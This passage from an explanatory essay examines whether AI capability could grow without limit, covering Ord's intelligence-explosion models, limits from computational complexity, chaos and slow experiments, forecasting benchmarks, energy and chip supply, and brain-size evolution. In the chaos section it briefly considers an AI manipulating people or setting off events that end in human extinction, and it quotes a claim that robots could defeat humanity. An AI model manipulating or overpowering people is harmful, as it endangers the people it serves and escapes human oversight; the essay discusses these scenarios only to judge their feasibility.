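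For f(A) = A(1 + log A), the total is infinite, so A stays finite at every date. Moravec gives the solution, a double exponential. Starting from 1, A is about 6 after one unit of time, about 600 after two and about 190 million after three. Squaring the bracket brings back the singularity, after one unit of time. Ord thinks a growth rule close to A log A could arise if each AI researcher benefited slightly from the others, so that individual productivity rose with the logarithm of their number. But such rules occupy a narrow range in equations like these, and growth would fall back below it if ideas became a little harder to find.

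The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time that self-improvement takes. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately starting to produce further gains. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease.

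Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and each loop adds A² to it. In the continuous version, with p = 2, A becomes infinite in the time of a single loop. In the step-by-step version, A is 2 after the first loop, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth, more than three million, but it is always finite. If the loops have a fixed length, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so no rule for the size of the gains can produce a singularity.

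Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time, and gains that add up to infinity. If the loops take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, their total length is infinite, because this is the harmonic series. There is then no singularity even if each loop multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, the total is about 101 months, and by then even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on will have carried A past every finite level.

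Solomonoff described a loop that speeds up in this way. He assumed that a community of computer scientists of fixed size would halve the cost of computing every four years, and that money spent on AI would enlarge this community. Once AI had doubled the community, costs would halve in two years, so the same money would buy more AI, and so on. In Solomonoff's equations, the size of the community and the computing power that a dollar buys both become infinite after 4.62 years if each year's spending could buy, at the initial price, AI equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending, this takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within about 11 years.

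Ord simplifies the idea to the series in Chalmers's argument from speed. If AI systems do all the research that improves the computers they run on, each doubling of speed halves the time to the next one. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit within 48 months.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. At month 48, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 64 times faster. The twentieth doubling comes after 61.5 months, when they are about a million times faster.

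The minimum loop length removes the singularity, but it delays a millionfold improvement by only thirteen and a half months. With a six-month minimum, the twenty doublings needed for that improvement would take twelve years. For anyone worried about how fast AI could advance, the minimum matters more than whether the curve has a vertical asymptote. These figures assume that doublings stay equally hard, but in practice each one has required more labour and capital.

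Ord finds it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while developing a better method for the main stage of training might take months. An AI can revise the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But the fastest revisions change only a small part of the system, and their gains would probably run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same.

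Doubling time does not determine generation time. A loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. If the gains per loop keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the loop stays the same length. Shrinking doubling times therefore show that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it is heading for a singularity.

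### Four phases

If each loop raises capability by a fixed percentage and the generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The loop gets shorter, so the growth rate itself rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The loop can't get any shorter. Capability grows exponentially again, but at the pace of machines.
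4. Capability approaches its ceiling, passes an inflection point and levels off.

In this account, the process has two separate limits, one on the growth rate and one on capability. The growth rate stops rising at the end of the second phase because the loop has a minimum length. This is not evidence of where the capability ceiling lies, though people might take it as the first sign of a plateau. If capability then doubled every month, it would take ten months to reach a ceiling a thousand times higher and two and a half years to reach one a billion times higher.

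The economy may already have moved from one exponential to a faster one more than once. Sandberg describes work by the economist Robin Hanson, who fitted estimates of world output over the past two million years to a few exponential periods, which seem to match hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. Each change was quick compared with the doubling time before it. Hanson's data contain only two such changes, and estimates of Stone Age output are rough, so this is at most a precedent for the first three phases. The industrial economy also overtook the farming economy before it levelled off, so that period of growth ended without reaching a ceiling.

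### What a stretch of data can show

In the simple power-law model, one good measurement of p would settle whether AI progress is heading for a singularity, but Ord shows that this certainty comes from the choice of equation. In general, the outcome depends on growth at every level of capability from the current one upwards, and faster growth at one level can offset slower growth at another. A measured exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither can confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about growth beyond the data.

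Even a clear acceleration in growth doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and never reaches a singularity. Someone used to power laws would conclude from the same three months that growth is hyperbolic.

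Growth curves with exponents just above and just below 1 are hard to tell apart. With a first doubling of one year, an exponent of 1.01 produces a thousandfold gain in 9.7 years, and an exponent of 0.99 produces it in 10.3. Only the first curve has a singularity, but no existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish the two. The difference would also matter little for a long time, since the singularity is about 145 years away.

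An equation can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Thorstad cites a 1960 forecast that world population would become infinite in 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues based the forecast on nearly 2,000 years of population estimates (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) and fitted their curve to 24 of them (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and on the fitted curve it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

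Shendruk finds that the formula worked until the 1990s, while Sandberg finds that population departed from the curve at about 1970. Either way, the formula held for some time after its publication, and nothing in the two millennia of earlier data showed where it would fail. Sandberg also describes a later version of the model, in which the square of the population still drives growth but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. This removes the singularity and makes the year 2000 the inflection point. AI companies face a similar limit because training new systems takes time.

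The population forecast failed because of a limit that forecasters could have examined directly, before growth slowed. Ord similarly recommends that AI researchers not only measure the exponent but also study how it is changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their main training loops take.

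## Problems that more intelligence cannot solve

Even if AI capability followed the steepest of these growth curves, performance on some tasks would barely improve, because the limit lies in the task. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two kinds of task that leave little room to improve on human ability. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that no intelligence could do it well. Noughts and crosses is their example of an easy task, since most people learn as children how to force a draw and a superintelligence could never beat them. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), from the same research project, gives pinball as an example of a hard one. Chess fits neither category, because people play it well but computers have shown since 1997 that much better play is possible.

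Luck can also cap success. Suppose that in a two-player card game, the deal alone decides 80% of rounds, split evenly between the players, and the more skilful player wins the rest. Even a perfect player would then win only 60% of rounds against any weaker opponent.

### Computational complexity

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer that can solve it only up to size 50 needs about a million (2^20) times more power to reach size 70. If the problem takes n² steps instead, the same increase in power lets the computer solve it at a size about a thousand times larger.

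The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case, the work required by every known exact method grows exponentially with the number of cities. Walsh argues that even exponential improvement in AI would not be enough to solve the hardest problems of this kind. Other problems are undecidable, which means that no method gives a correct answer in every case. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, gives the example of predicting what an arbitrary computer program will do. A superintelligence trying to predict another might have no better option than to simulate it, which would take a great deal of computation. But undecidability rules out only a method that works for all programs, and people routinely predict what particular programs will do.

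Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that we can learn little from complexity theory about what an AI could achieve, because the theory's best-known results concern exact answers in the worst case. Researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, which for a delivery company is as good as the shortest route. *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise says that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability. Walsh accepts that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well in practice, but points out that these have limits too, and that some problems are hard to solve even approximately.

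It may also be possible to avoid the hard problem. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency obtains encrypted information without solving the mathematical problem that protects it. The agency has stolen keys, introduced weaknesses into software, and intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them.

Naam applied complexity to self-improvement in an essay that Branwen quotes. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. The 70% figure is also correct only if a designer with an intelligence of 2 can produce a mind of no more than the square root of 2, or about 1.4. By that rule the original team, with an intelligence of 1, could have produced a mind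 of no more than 1, so it could not have built the AI.

A consistent version starts from the team having built an AI of intelligence 2. If each generation has the same time and computing power, and does work in proportion to its intelligence, the next two reach 2.8 and 3.4, and the series approaches a ceiling of 4. If each AI generation has twice as long to work, the ceiling is 8. The ceiling therefore depends on the budget of time and computing power as well as the difficulty of the problem, and Branwen's main complaint about Naam's argument is that it holds this budget fixed.

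Complexity limits people as much as machines. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, as long as they had better shortcuts than ours.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double at a fixed interval, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten intervals, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

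AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a simplified game in which a ball bounces between three discs. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. An initial error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, enough to make the ball miss a disc entirely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from positioning the ball more precisely than this initial error, so no intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce. With an initial error a thousand times larger, the forecast would fail after about eight bounces, so a thousandfold improvement in precision extends it by only about four.

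Weather forecasting is the best-studied case. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), errors in AI weather models double about every 1.5 to 2.3 days. At that rate, starting data ten times more precise would extend a forecast by five to eight days. In 2019, useful forecasts reached about ten days ahead, up from seven days three decades earlier. That year, *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* by Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the same tenfold improvement in a conventional model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The team started the model from several nearly identical states, which differed by a tenth of the real uncertainty in the data, and found that the improvement would add at most five days. By day 15, the forecasts had little more in common than random samples of the weather for that time of year. One predicted slightly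 mild weather for northern Europe during what turned out to be a cold spell.

A further tenfold improvement would probably extend forecasts by less. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grow fastest, because disturbances in small, quick movements of air spread to larger ones. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it implies that forecasts would have a finite limit even with near-perfect measurements.

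*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI weather models rival physics-based ones although they lack the butterfly effect. It attributes both facts to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest movements of air. An AI model can learn how these movements affect the weather on average without tracking them, so it avoids the errors they would introduce. The version of Pangu-Weather that predicts a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that predicts an hour at a time, errors grow more realistically, but forecasts are useful for only two days.

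These models also show that estimates of what is impossible can be badly wrong. One earlier calculation suggested that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10^30 years of data, but AI models learned to do it from about forty years. The calculation assumed a forecaster that searches the records for a day resembling today, whereas a neural network learns general patterns in how the weather changes.

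Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the conventional two-week limit on weather forecasts. They adjusted the starting conditions of an AI model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched the weather that had actually followed. This cut its error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the method depends on knowing the outcome, and nobody knows whether such starting conditions can be found in time for a real forecast. The same conditions reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21% at best, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast. Other AI models lack the butterfly effect, and if GraphCast does too, it may also be easier to predict than the real atmosphere.

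Chaos rules out some elaborate stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because a small uncertainty would grow too large for it to predict the outcome. An AI also could not control people by simulating their brains in detail if chaos among the neurons made the simulation diverge from the real brain within about a second. It could still use general knowledge of how people tend to behave, as human manipulators do.

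Many plans don't require detailed prediction. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, since people achieve their goals in the same chaotic world. It adds that a chaotic system may be controllable even when it is unpredictable. Rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, for example, and good pinball players avoid the chaos by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp. Chaos would keep AI near human level only if people had already found most of the world's predictable patterns, which is hard to believe while science continues to progress.

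### Forecasting human events

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that people are already close to the limit on some important tasks. They use the term "irreducible error" for mistakes that no forecaster could avoid because the events involve chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

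The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how such a limit works. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22 on average. One who correctly says 70% averages 0.21, and nobody can do better without learning something that changes the odds.

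Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is now close to being tested. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance, although four of the professionals each beat every bot.

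Results from ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute judges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that the results are more consistent with AI matching the best human forecasters than with AI beating them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions, but considers it unresolved how well AI can forecast what would happen if some other event occurred first.

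Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts parity, but an AI would also pass through parity on its way to a large lead. If the bots stay level with professionals for several years while AI improves at other tasks, that will be good evidence of a nearby ceiling. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, already provide some evidence of one. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the market price they had been given. But a market price combines the judgement of many people, so it is harder to match than a typical expert.

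*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people can't tell from their own failures how random the world is. Human accuracy at predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Anyone who had concluded that the remaining error was irreducible would have been badly wrong. Proteins are a favourable example, though, because a given protein usually folds the same way each time, whereas an election can depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

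### Waiting for experiments

Some questions can't be answered from existing evidence. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may be good for them, or healthy people may be more likely to take it, and the same records could fit both explanations. Raye points out that no amount of intelligence is enough to distinguish causes that would leave identical records. Someone has to intervene, for example by giving the vitamin to half of a group at random, and then wait to see which half lives longer.

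In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much a little more intelligence helps when something else, such as a physical process, limits the speed of progress. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the total only from ten years to eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably won't let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on people, whether in medicine or economic policy. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but their mistakes are dangerous, so developers could expand road tests only gradually, and the process took more than two decades.

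More intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments. If one candidate drug in ten works, a company needs ten trials on average to find a success. If an AI chose candidates well enough that half of them worked, the company would need only two trials on average and could run both at once, but each would still take eight years. Experiments therefore limit how soon a discovery arrives more than how many discoveries an AI could eventually make. AI research also has to wait for experiments, but they run on computers instead of patients.

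### When a small lead is enough

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence because prediction has limits. In AI Impacts' summary of their argument, intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones such as running a company. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and that selecting for those would produce the same pattern. It also notes that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. It expects a superintelligence's advantage to be smaller than many people assume, but not close to zero.

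Each of these limits applies to particular tasks, so an AI that had reached the ceiling in weather forecasting could still improve at mathematics or engineering. Even at a task with a low ceiling, a small improvement can be enough to beat a rival. The perfect card player who wins 60% of games would win about 98% of 101-game matches. Branwen similarly calculates that a chess program that won 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

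Trading can magnify a small advantage in the same way. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has a Brier score only 0.01 better, on average, than one who says 60%. But if the second forecaster sells a contract that pays $1 when the event happens for 60 cents, which seems a fair price to them, the first can buy it and make an average profit of 10 cents, a return of 17%.

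## How far computing hardware can grow

An AI that had run out of better algorithms could still gain from more computing power. People therefore often respond to arguments from diminishing returns by saying that better hardware would keep AI improving even if software gains leveled off. That depends on how much computing power physics allows and how fast the world can build the hardware.

### The energy cost of a calculation

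Chips turn electricity into heat, so the energy used by each operation determines how much computing a given power supply can support. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that part of this cost is unavoidable. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states, 0 and 1, become one, and the lost information has to leave the machine as heat. The minimum energy is

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

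Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

The comparison overstates the gap, because one operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit operation must switch at least 30 transistors, and the number grows roughly with the square of the bit width, which gives about 500 for a 16-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, the gap shrinks to about 500,000-fold, or 5.7 orders of magnitude.

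Ordinary silicon chips can't reach Landauer's limit. A transistor running at the limit would make constant errors, and reliable switching probably takes ten to a hundred times more energy. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated a range for each of these energy requirements and sampled many combinations. Their central estimate is that silicon chips could become 207 times as efficient as the H100, and the range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

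Over the 15 years before the study, the energy efficiency of graphics processors, which include the H100, doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take 21 years, and newer chips have already achieved part of that improvement.

The estimate covers only the current kind of digital chip, which discards most of the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that this approach, called reversible computing, has no known energy limit in classical physics. A 2012 processor used part of the idea by recycling energy in its clock circuit, which cut its total energy consumption by 24%. Extending the method to a whole chip would require an almost complete redesign, and nobody has shown that this would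 be practical for AI.

### Distance and total energy

Very large machines also face delays, because no signal travels faster than light. In one tick of the H100's clock, light covers 16 centimetres. A signal needs about 6,000 ticks to cross a data centre a kilometre wide, and 78 million to cross a computer the size of the Earth. The delay limits how quickly distant parts of one mind could respond to each other, but not the total amount of computing. A million AI copies working on separate problems would hardly be affected.

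Total computing depends on the energy supply. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to *AI data centers*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. The table starts from 30 gigawatts and shows how far computing could grow with larger energy supplies. The last column assumes that chips improve 207-fold, so it somewhat overstates the growth still possible from today's newest chips.

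| Energy supply | Power | Increase in power | Increase in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity generation today | 3.5 × 10^12 watts | about 100-fold | about 20,000-fold |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 watts | about 6 million-fold | about a billion-fold |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | about 10^16-fold | about 10^18-fold |

Solar panels that captured even 1% of the Earth's sunlight could power a ten-million-fold increase in computing. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold in the six years since 2020. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, as one of the essays discussed earlier assumes, each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of capability. Growth since 2020 has provided four of these increases, and 1% of the Earth's sunlight would allow seven more. Only experiments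 on AI systems can show how much intelligence each one adds.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, estimates that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. The paper describes three feedback loops: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, and run the factories that make chips. The software loop could start first because it needs no new equipment. Better chip designs take longer to reach production, and expanding production requires construction and physical labour. If the software loop stalled, the two hardware loops could still drive an intelligence explosion, though it would be more gradual at first.

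80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why the hardware loops might attract heavy investment. If a chip cost $2 an hour to run and did the work of a skilled office worker, it could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and investors would put trillions of dollars into making more. The profit per chip would fall as more chips became available for the same work, so the boom would last only as long as people kept finding valuable new work for them. The time needed to build factories would also delay the boom.

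### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates several growth rates for AI computing. The computing used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so this growth requires spending on chips to rise by nearly 70% a year. The total stock of AI computing, which includes chips sold in earlier years, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

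Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. That doesn't mean computing has passed the inflection point of an S-curve, because each year still adds far more capacity than the year before. Epoch AI finds that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Growth in raw chip power may also understate growth in useful work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold.

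The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If its chips did useful work 30% of the time, it could repeat the largest training run known to Epoch AI, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, in roughly 13 days. Companies disclose little about their recent models, so larger runs may already have happened, and the fivefold trend is less certain after early 2025. Meta plans to have a site with more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

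### What could slow it down

The compute used in training runs can't keep growing faster than the world's stock of chips. Part of its growth has come from longer runs, and Epoch AI finds that run length has increased about 1.4-fold a year. Beyond about nine months, a company does better to finish the run and start again with newer chips and methods. The longest runs should reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

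AI companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their computing could grow hardly any faster than chip production.

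Production would then have to speed up, at enormous cost. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that this spending would have to more than double annually to keep the leading companies' computing power growing fourfold a year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $32 trillion in 2032, more than a quarter of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy, which the hardware feedback loops would have to achieve.

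Construction time also limits how fast computing can grow. A company can rent a few hundred chips immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and an advanced chip factory four to five, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025). Investors also want to see what one generation of equipment earns before they pay for one ten times larger. The article estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

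So far the slowdown hasn't arrived. The article assumed that OpenAI's computing was growing 2.2-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, by November 2026 OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling every year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Meta's planned giant site is also now expected sooner than the article's date of late 2029 or 2030. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the longest delays begin only when companies need new chip factories, but it suggests that enough money and urgency can shorten the earlier delays.

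The sources disagree about whether money will run short. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for computing that Anthropic will use, under a plan the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. It concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Most of the lenders relied on promises from Broadcom and Google to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. On the largest loan, lenders with Broadcom's protection and first claim on repayment accepted 5.75% interest, while lenders with neither asked for 8.5%. Both guarantors profit from selling the equipment, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt them at the same time as the lenders needed their help.

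The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from three companies that supply computing power, argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI also found in June 2026 that the five largest builders of data centres were about to spend more on them than their businesses brought in. Together these findings suggest that companies can raise the money for the next few years but can no longer pay for growth out of income. Each further increase will depend on lenders' confidence in future AI revenue.

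AI chips are already scarce. The hourly price of renting one rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, although newer chips do more for each dollar. Despite these pressures, growth in training compute, cost and power is likely to continue through 2030, according to Epoch AI's dashboard.

### Moore's law as a series of S-curves

A series of technologies sustained Moore's law. The futurist Ray Kurzweil traces the growth in computing per dollar back past the microchip to separate transistors, vacuum tubes, relays and electromechanical calculators. Each technology improved quickly and then levelled off, and another replaced it. As long as the replacements arrive on time, the series of S-curves approximates an exponential. Suppose each technology improves computing a hundredfold in ten years and then stops. Two in a row improve it ten-thousandfold in twenty years. If the second arrives five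 years late, the same improvement takes twenty-five years.

Transistor leakage shows how a replacement can remove an apparent limit. A little current escapes through a transistor even when it isn't switching. As chipmakers shrank transistor features from 1,000 nanometres to 100, the power lost to leakage rose from about 0.01% of the power used in switching to about 10%. In the early 2000s, the industry projected that leakage would dominate within the decade. In the 2010s, manufacturers moved to transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel, which leak far less. By Ho and colleagues' figures, 80 billion of the older transistors would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of the newer ones would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

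Other parts of the chip have had no similar fix. The energy needed to charge a given length of wire at a given voltage has barely changed since 2007. Chip designers have saved energy by calculating with shorter numbers. Moving from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per operation about sixteenfold, but numbers can't be shorter than one bit.

Progress across the whole series has also slowed. Computations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Over twenty years, the earlier rate gives a 10,000-fold improvement and the later one only about 170-fold.

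Past replacements of one computing technology by another are good evidence that progress can continue after a technology reaches its limit, but weaker evidence that a successor will arrive on schedule. Landauer's limit also applies to every machine that erases bits, whatever it is made of.

### What a shortage of chips would do to AI

Slower growth in computing would slow AI progress in at least two ways. Training runs would grow less from one model to the next, and researchers would have to run fewer or smaller experiments, so they would find fewer software improvements. Epoch AI expects both effects but does not quantify them. For example, if better software made each chip three times as effective every year, and growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, growth in effective compute would fall from fifteenfold to 7.5-fold. It would fall further if software research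 also slowed, and how much further would depend on whether that research can progress without more chips.

Such a slowdown would delay a given level of computing but not rule it out. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes 4.3 years at fivefold annual growth and 7.5 years at 2.5-fold. If computing grew only as fast as chip performance per dollar now improves, by 49% a year, the same increase would take about 17 years. Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029 even if the leading companies run out of chips to take from others. With flat spending, the stock of chips would still grow for years, new chips would keep improving, and companies could still do research on the computing they had.

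A shortage could turn into a plateau if spending stopped growing and chips stopped improving. If chips last about five years, the world's stock would level off at five years' worth of purchases, because each new chip would only replace an old one. Doubling the budget would double that stock, which would still be far below the limits set by energy and heat.

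## Brains, human ability and the question of a human-level ceiling

One argument for a ceiling near human ability comes from biology, since the physical limits on computing are far above that level. People dominate the planet largely because they are intelligent, so natural selection should have kept making them more intelligent as long as that helped them survive and reproduce. Yet human brains seem to have stopped growing over evolutionary time. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates from fossil skulls that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, about as many as people have today (*In the Light of Evolution*, 2013). If growth stopped because extra intelligence had become nearly useless, an AI that passed human level might gain little from going further.

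### What a bigger brain costs

Natural selection favours intelligence only as far as it helps produce surviving offspring. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes how much a larger brain improves thinking from how many more descendants that improvement brings. Selection for larger brains stops if either gain is too small to outweigh the drawbacks. His example is the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, who had one child. A clever individual's ideas also benefit neighbours who did not have to feed the brain that produced them, so selection could stop increasing intelligence well before it reaches the level best for the group.

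The human brain needs a lot of energy. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, every billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, in both rodents and primates. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons needs 516 kilocalories a day, or a quarter of the body's energy. *From fossils to mind* puts the share at 20%, though the brain makes up only 2% of the body's weight. It adds that a child's brain uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy while its connections are forming, and that other people have to provide most of that food.

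Apes that eat raw food may be unable to get enough energy for a human-sized brain. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that a great ape doesn't have enough hours in the day to feed both a very large body and a very large brain. One hypothesis is that cooking lifted this limit by making food quicker to eat and richer in energy. Herculano-Houzel estimates that *Homo erectus* had 62 billion neurons, and modern humans have over a third more. If the cooking hypothesis is right, food limited the apes' brain size, so their brain size doesn't show that more intelligence would have been of no benefit.

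A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but not why brains have stopped growing, since plenty of people with larger than average heads are born safely. He accepts that recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains.

None of these limits applies to a computer in the same way. A human brain runs on about 25 watts, while the world's AI computing draws roughly 30 gigawatts, as much as 1.2 billion brains. Nerve signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, and light in an optical fibre is at least a million times faster. Computers have limits of their own, but the size of the human brain is evidence about what benefited a foraging primate, not about how intelligent a system can be.

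### Three times the brain of a chimpanzee

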